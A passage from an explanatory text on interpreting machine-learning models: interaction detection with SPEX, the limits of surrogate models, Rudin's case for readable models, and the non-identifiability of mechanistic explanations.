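Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study a mistake by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. In a version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading away from five people on the track. Pulling a lever would switch the trolley's direction and might strain the reader's muscles. The model has to say whether "You should not pull the lever" is true. The sensible answer is "true", but GPT-4o mini answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

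Shapley values for single words attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle, in which these words occur together.

In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a test on complete text. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" hardly changed the answers, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is the best evidence that SPEX found something useful, because the test used ordinary sentences and the model's answers improved.

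This result is weaker evidence of a four-way interaction, because "pulling" and "lever" might explain the whole improvement and the account includes no result for replacing only those two. The failure rate also depends on a cut-off between "true" and "false", which can make four separate effects look like an interaction, as in the majority vote. Each word can be the original or a synonym, so a full factorial has only 16 versions of the puzzle. Recording the log-odds of "true" for each version would show whether the four words interact.

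The explanation was less useful for the small Llama model, which answered the same puzzle correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX traced its errors largely to the last sentence, about stretching, but deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to only 20.8%.

### Many small interactions

Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail if the response is not sparse. Suppose a 500-word text has one interaction with a coefficient of 1, and each of its other 124,749 pairs has a coefficient of +0.01 or −0.01 at random. The small coefficients contribute about 12.5 to the variance and the large one contributes 1. With 256 sums per fraction, each sum contains about 487 small coefficients, which typically add up to about ±0.22, so SPEX would find the large interaction easily. But a surrogate with that term alone would have an R² of only 7%, so the explanation would be correct but omit nearly everything that determines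 the score.

An interaction of 0.3 would be hard to find in the same text. The small terms would flip about 9% of its signs, or more than four of the 50, and the basic decoder can handle only three errors. Using 16 masks per fraction instead of 256 would make the search take far less computation, but the typical contamination would rise from 0.22 to 0.88, nearly as large as the biggest coefficient.

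Trees have a similar problem, because splitting on any one word would reduce the error very little. Neither method can list thousands of small effects from a few thousand queries, and no reader could use such a list anyway.

An analyst can find out whether her surrogate is incomplete by calculating R² on fresh random masks. R² also lets her bound the error of each coefficient. Over all masks, the surrogate's mean squared error equals the sum of the squared errors of all its coefficients, including those it sets to zero, so no coefficient can be off by more than the square root of the mean squared error. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and R² is 0.76, the mean squared error is 0.24 × 4 = 0.96, and no coefficient is off by more than 0.98. An interaction reported as 1.5 must then be positive. CUBE can't provide this bound, which is reliable only if there are enough test masks to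 estimate the error well.

### Reading a text with half its words missing

All of these figures describe how the model responds to masked text. A random mask of a 400-word review hides 200 words on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Even among 28,000 random masks, there would almost certainly be none that hides fewer than 140 words. The analyst wants to explain the model's answer to the complete review, but she fits and tests her surrogate on texts missing about half their words. A high R² on those texts doesn't show that the surrogate is accurate for the complete review.

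The model may also process these texts differently. In the language experiments, Kang and colleagues replaced each masked word with a marker for an unknown word, and a review with 200 such markers is unlike anything a customer would submit. The model might react to the markers or to the broken grammar around them. Molnar and colleagues' objection to unrealistic queries therefore applies to almost every query in the design. Masking whole sentences or documents does less damage because it leaves the remaining sentences intact, though some of these may refer to people or events that only the masked text introduced.

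The analyst could hide fewer words, as LIME in effect does by giving more weight to masks close to the full text. If she hides 10% of the words instead of half, both words of a given pair are missing from about 1% of the queries instead of 25%. In 7,000 queries, that is about 70 instead of 1,750, so interactions become much harder to estimate. The levels would also no longer be balanced, so she would have to estimate the coefficients by regression rather than from simple averages.

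It takes less computation to use masks only to find candidates and then test a few of them in complete text. For the review, she could replace "never fails" with "always manages", then change each word separately and compare the scores. Butler and colleagues did something similar with the trolley puzzle. The paraphrase tests showed that rewording alone can change an answer, so she should also make comparable changes to words that have little effect in the surrogate.

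## What a close surrogate does not show about the network

A high R² on the queries an analyst ran is evidence only that the surrogate matches the network on those queries. She needs separate evidence for each of three further claims: that the surrogate matches the network on other inputs, that it describes the world, and that it describes the computation inside the network.

### Between the levels

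Suppose two small networks each take two factors, A and B, coded −1 and +1. The sum network computes |A + B| − 1, and the difference network computes 1 − |A − B|. An analyst who runs the full factorial on both gets the same four outputs from each, so she fits the same surrogate, AB, to both with no error.

| Codes of A and B | Sum network | Difference network | Surrogate AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| both low or both high | +1 | +1 | +1 |
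| one low, the other high | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A high, B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both at 0.5 | 0 | +1 | 0.25 |
| both at 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

At the centre, where both factors are halfway between their levels, the sum network returns −1 and the difference network returns +1. If a positive output means approval, the two networks give the same decision for all four applicants in the factorial, but only the difference network approves the applicant at the centre.

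Both networks return exactly AB whenever either factor is at its low or high level, whatever the value of the other factor. An analyst who starts at any corner and gradually moves one factor to its other level will therefore find the surrogate correct all the way. Of the nine queries in a three-level factorial, only the one at the centre distinguishes the networks. The surrogate's R² is 1 on the corners, but only 0.2 for either network if the test inputs are spread evenly over the whole square.

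A centre query sets every numerical factor halfway between its levels and takes one run, however many factors there are. All the codes are 0 there, so the surrogate predicts its constant term, which in a full factorial is the average of the corner responses. If the network's output at the centre differs from that average, the response is curved somewhere between the levels.

The centre query doesn't show which factor causes the bend, and it misses bends that cancel each other. A network that computes |A| − |B| returns 0 at all four corners and at the centre, but it returns 1 when A is high and B is in the middle. Queries at the midpoints of the edges would reveal the bends in this network but miss those in the sum and difference networks, so the analyst needs both centre and edge queries. All of these queries can miss a jump within a narrow range of one input, which is a reason to add test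 queries at random points across the region. Yes/no inputs have no midpoint, so she should repeat the centre query for the numerical factors at several combinations of the yes/no inputs.

All these checks assume that test queries resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. A network can respond differently to test queries than to ordinary inputs.

### Close to the network, further from the world

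A surrogate copies the network's mistakes along with everything else. If it reproduced the negative premiums on the insurance grid, it would be faithful to the network and useless as a guide to prices. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures this gap with a linearity score. For a network f and the linear formula g that best fits its outputs,

linearity score = 1 − (average of (f − g)²) / (variance of f)

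The linearity score is the R² of a linear surrogate, measured against the network's outputs. On new data it can fall slightly below 0. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve x sin(x), with a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network fitted the curve with an R² of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01. The curve is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat.

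The main example uses the Medical Insurance Cost data, not the file behind Barton's grid. Eshbaugh trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's linearity score was 0.9186, which most analysts would call a close match. The results against the recorded costs were as follows.

| Model | R² against recorded costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
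| Linear regression fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate was less accurate than both the network and an ordinary regression of the same form. Its close match to the network was therefore no evidence that it had captured what made the network better than a regression.

Part of this result follows from algebra. The regression has the smallest squared error of any linear formula on the costs it was fitted to. The surrogate is also a linear formula, but it was fitted to the network's output, so it can't have a smaller squared error than the regression on those records. For a readable linear model of medical costs, it is better to fit the model to the costs themselves.

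The size of the drop is harder to explain. The surrogate leaves 33% of the variance in costs unexplained, and the regression leaves 22%. If both formulas are least-squares fits on the same records, the difference of 11 percentage points is the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. That would be 11 of the 13 points that the network leaves unexplained, so a linear correction would raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Training normally removes errors that are this easy to correct. Differences between the training and test records, or some detail of the fitting, may account for much of the drop, so 0.67 is weak evidence of how much accuracy surrogates usually lose.

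Eshbaugh tested the surrogate outside the range of the training data in an experiment on California house values. He trained a network only on homes in the middle 80% by income, then applied the network and its surrogate to the lowest and highest tenths. The errors below are root-mean-square errors against the actual values.

| Homes by income | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
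|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

For the lowest incomes, the surrogate no longer matched the network well, although the network was almost as accurate as before. For the highest incomes, the surrogate matched the network as closely as in the middle group, but the network had become so inaccurate that the surrogate predicted house values better. An analyst who knew only the linearity scores would have worried about the low-income group, although the network was less accurate for the high-income group.

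An accurate network is only one of many possible models of its data. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) discusses what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models predict equally well but process the data in substantially different ways. Two lenders could train equally accurate networks on the same records, but one network might rely mainly on income and the other on savings. Perfect surrogates of the two networks would then give different accounts of who repays loans.

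### Two mechanisms for one function

Suppose that a surrogate matches the network on every possible input. It still doesn't show how the network arrives at its answers. Many networks use a neuron called a ReLU, written relu(s), which outputs s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network can compute an absolute value in at least two ways:

|s| = relu(s) + relu(−s)

|s| = 2relu(s) − s

The sum network can be built with two neurons or with one. The two-neuron version has one neuron for positive values of s = A + B and another for negative values. The one-neuron version has a single ReLU and a direct connection that carries −s to the output. Both versions subtract 1 at the end, and before that step both give 3 when s is 3 or −3. Their outputs are the same for every input, so no query can distinguish them.

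An analyst with access to the network's internals can tell the versions apart by experimenting on them. If she forces relu(s) to 0 while A and B are both high, the two-neuron version returns −1 and the one-neuron version returns −3. This difference matters to an engineer who wants to edit the network or remove neurons, but not to an applicant, who would get the same decision from either version.

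A term in a surrogate therefore need not correspond to anything inside the network. The surrogate AB matches both versions at the corners, but neither version multiplies A by B.

### The case for a readable model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against relying on surrogates when a model affects people's lives. She reasons that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary, so an explanation of a model too complicated to understand must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell whether an explanation is correct can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

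This last step is less convincing when the analyst can query the network, because she can compare its output with the surrogate's for any applicant and tell whether that case belongs to the 10%. But matching outputs don't show whether the surrogate gives the right reasons, and Rudin considers this the more important problem.

Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

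A small invented example shows how this can happen. A model scores people only by their earlier arrests, giving 0 points for none or one and 6 points for two. The records contain people from group 1 with no arrests or two, and people from group 0 with one arrest. The formula

score = −3 + 3 × arrests + 3 × group

fits every record exactly. It adds three points for belonging to group 1, although the model ignores the group. A straight line can't follow the jump between one arrest and two, and the group term makes up the difference.

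A designed query would expose the error. For someone from group 1 with one arrest, the model gives 0 and the surrogate predicts 3. Rudin's example is therefore mainly evidence against surrogates fitted to records, where inputs are correlated. It also shows that a designed experiment can miss differences in scores between groups. If a model doesn't take race as an input, changing race in a query has no effect, but the model may still give one group higher scores because of differences in age or criminal history. An auditor needs records of real people to detect that.

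Rudin would call most surrogates "summaries of predictions", and in place of an opaque model she would use one that people can read. She rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features such as age or income. Her main evidence is a model that a computer found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

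- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- people with more than three earlier offences

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. This model had similar error rates to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items. Rudin adds that if clerks mistype 1% of the items, over half of COMPAS forms will contain an error. If mistakes are independent, the share is about 73%.

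The comparison is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS but weaker evidence about neural networks. Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning, and that it would probably be readable if its owners published it. Her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid is more relevant. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

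*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect this by connecting the Rashomon effect with the existence of simple, accurate models. If thousands of models predict equally well, some of them may be short. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones for most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. In Eshbaugh's insurance data, the network beat the linear regression by 0.87 to 0.78, but a short list of rules, which is readable without being linear, might have closed the gap.

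Rudin considers a rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She acknowledges that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that too broad a rule could discourage companies from useful work.

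### When the network has to stay

One objection to this advice is that many organisations can't follow it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) observes that insurers and lenders often lack the staff to develop their own readable models. They can either use basic ones, such as decision trees, which the paper considers uncompetitive, or buy a more accurate network off the shelf. It adds that models promoted as readable are often only partly so. But lack of staff is a problem of cost, and Rudin argues that when the decision is serious, a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

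The reply is more convincing for text, because Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for inputs that already have a clear meaning, such as age or the number of arrests. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can answer questions using several Wikipedia articles, as the language models in the last section did.

Some people who need to explain a network can't replace it because they don't own it. An auditor investigating a lender has to explain the model the lender uses, even if a better one exists. She may also be unable to inspect its weights. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that language models are often too large to run locally, or available only through their owner's interface, so people need methods that work without the weights. Designed queries meet this need. Rudin would object that secrecy is a business decision that the law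 could change. She is right about some models, but an auditor has to work with the access available now.

Another reply, from *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024), is to treat an explanation as a statistic of a function, just as an average is a statistic of a set of numbers. Leaving out most of the data doesn't make an average wrong. An average answers one question, and people misuse it when they take it to answer another. By this standard, an explanation needs a clear link to a question somebody wants answered.

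A counterfactual explanation has such a link. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with 1,000 dollars less debt, she knows what would need to change and that the answer applies only to her. Bordt and colleagues argue that methods that score the importance of each input, including LIME, mostly lack a clear link. These methods are all presented as measuring importance, but they give very different answers, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

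A main effect in a full factorial design passes this test because it is the average change in the response over a stated list of combinations. A LIME coefficient passes only if the analyst states the width of the neighbourhood. Rudin's "summaries of predictions" and the statistics of Bordt and colleagues are nearly the same idea. Rudin and Bordt's group disagree mainly about whether a summary is enough when a decision is serious.

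*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that a summary alone can be useful in medicine. Doctors' explanations often don't match the mental process behind their judgments, but their colleagues rely on those explanations anyway. The paper cites an experiment in which teams of radiologists and an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted parts of the image. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to a change in its input. A surrogate built from designed queries should also make such predictions easier.

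But the same article also reports studies in which some explanations made people rely on a system less critically, and some teams performed worse with explanations than without. Explanations with no content produced about as much trust as real ones. The benefit therefore depends on the kind of explanation and the people who use it, so measuring a surrogate's fidelity does not replace testing it with those people. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise defends post-hoc explanations only with clear limits and empirical validation.

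Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the comparison with doctors also has a limit. A manager who rejects a proposal because he fears for his own position may still give a good justification by citing a lack of money. But if the money appears, he will still refuse, so his stated reason was no guide to action. An analyst can test a surrogate for this fault. If the surrogate's explanation for a refusal is debt, she can lower the debt in a query and see whether the network approves the loan.

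### Explanations that fit equally well

The two versions of the sum network are an example of what statisticians call non-identifiability: the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem affects most common methods of interpreting networks. Its title comes from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of tests. Interpretation methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

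The paper defines an interpretability task by a distribution of queries, a set of admissible explanations and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from differences the analyst has declared unimportant. The definition covers explanations of a network's internal parts as well as surrogates for its outputs.

Aliasing fits this definition. The lender's analyst could not separate AB from CD with her first eight queries, but she could after running the other eight. Similarly, a centre query can separate the sum network from the difference network, which corner queries can't do. To separate the two versions of the sum network, she needs a different kind of query that changes something inside the network.

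As long as at least one admissible explanation matches the network's output exactly on every query, adding queries can rule out explanations but cannot add any. The analyst can also narrow the set by admitting fewer explanations, for example by preferring simple ones. Even if this leaves only one explanation, it may be wrong, as the lender's example showed with effect heredity.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes unidentifiability from three other problems. Estimates may vary by chance, as LIME's did. Every admissible explanation may fit badly, as any straight line does when a score dips in the middle. Or the analyst may measure one thing and make a claim about another, such as by treating a high linearity score as evidence about medical costs. More random draws can fix the first problem, but they don't make an unidentifiable task identifiable.

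Networks often have several internal routes to the same answer, which makes it especially hard to identify the mechanism behind it. In the paper's smallest example, two neurons, P and Q, each copy a yes/no input, and the network outputs "yes" if either neuron is on. An analyst who tests which neurons matter by switching off the others finds that P alone reproduces every answer, and so does Q alone. Preferring smaller explanations doesn't settle which one to choose, because P and Q are interchangeable.

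She can resolve the tie by forcing P on while the input is "no". The network then outputs "yes", which the explanation with only Q does not predict. Forcing Q on rules out the explanation with only P, so only the explanation with both neurons remains. According to the paper, this was easy because the example was so small. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates.

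It also recommends repeating an analysis on copies of the network with random weights. In one test, simple classifiers called probes used the internal activity of the language model BERT to predict whether a film review was positive. The probes did better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. The activity contained information about whether a review was positive, but the probes' success was not evidence that BERT had learned to compute it.

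The same comparison with a random network means something different for a surrogate of inputs and outputs. A random network is still a function, so if income raises its score, the main effect of income is real. The comparison can show whether the effect in the trained network is larger than random weights typically produce. If it isn't, the analyst has little reason to attribute the effect to training.

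### Thousands of accounts of one small network

Looking inside a network doesn't by itself solve the problem. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm that a network's neurons and connections carry out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria lead to a single algorithm. Nobody knows the correct explanation for most networks, as Molnar and colleagues point out, so Méloux's team chose networks small enough to list the candidate explanations.

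They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two yes/no inputs is 1. They then tried every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly when run on their own. Next, they interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, 536 combinations of gates were consistent with a circuit's activity, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

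Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They took two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different ways of assigning their steps to neurons. Although this test intervenes inside the network, as the test of P and Q did, it left many candidates.

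As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but there was no clear further drop after four gates.

These counts may exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits that differ by one connection are counted separately, and some that look like alternatives may be parts of one redundant mechanism, like P and Q. The networks are also tiny, although Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that language models might behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show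 why.

The XOR network is much simpler to describe by its inputs and outputs alone. With both coded as −1 and +1, XOR is −AB. Four queries are enough to find this formula, and it is the only one in the general expansion that fits the results. The surrogate is unique because it only has to match the network's outputs for four inputs, without describing its neurons.

Whether an explanation has to be unique depends on its use. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that works, but someone who claims to have found the network's algorithm needs evidence against the alternatives.

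The same requirement applies to surrogates and circuits. For a surrogate, an analyst should state which inputs she queried, which terms she allowed and which other formulas fit equally well. For a circuit, she should state which neurons she changed, which algorithms she considered and which others pass the same test. If several explanations remain, she can report what they have in common. After her first eight queries, the lender's analyst reported that there were no interactions. She could have reported instead that the interactions AB and CD add up to zero, which was true.
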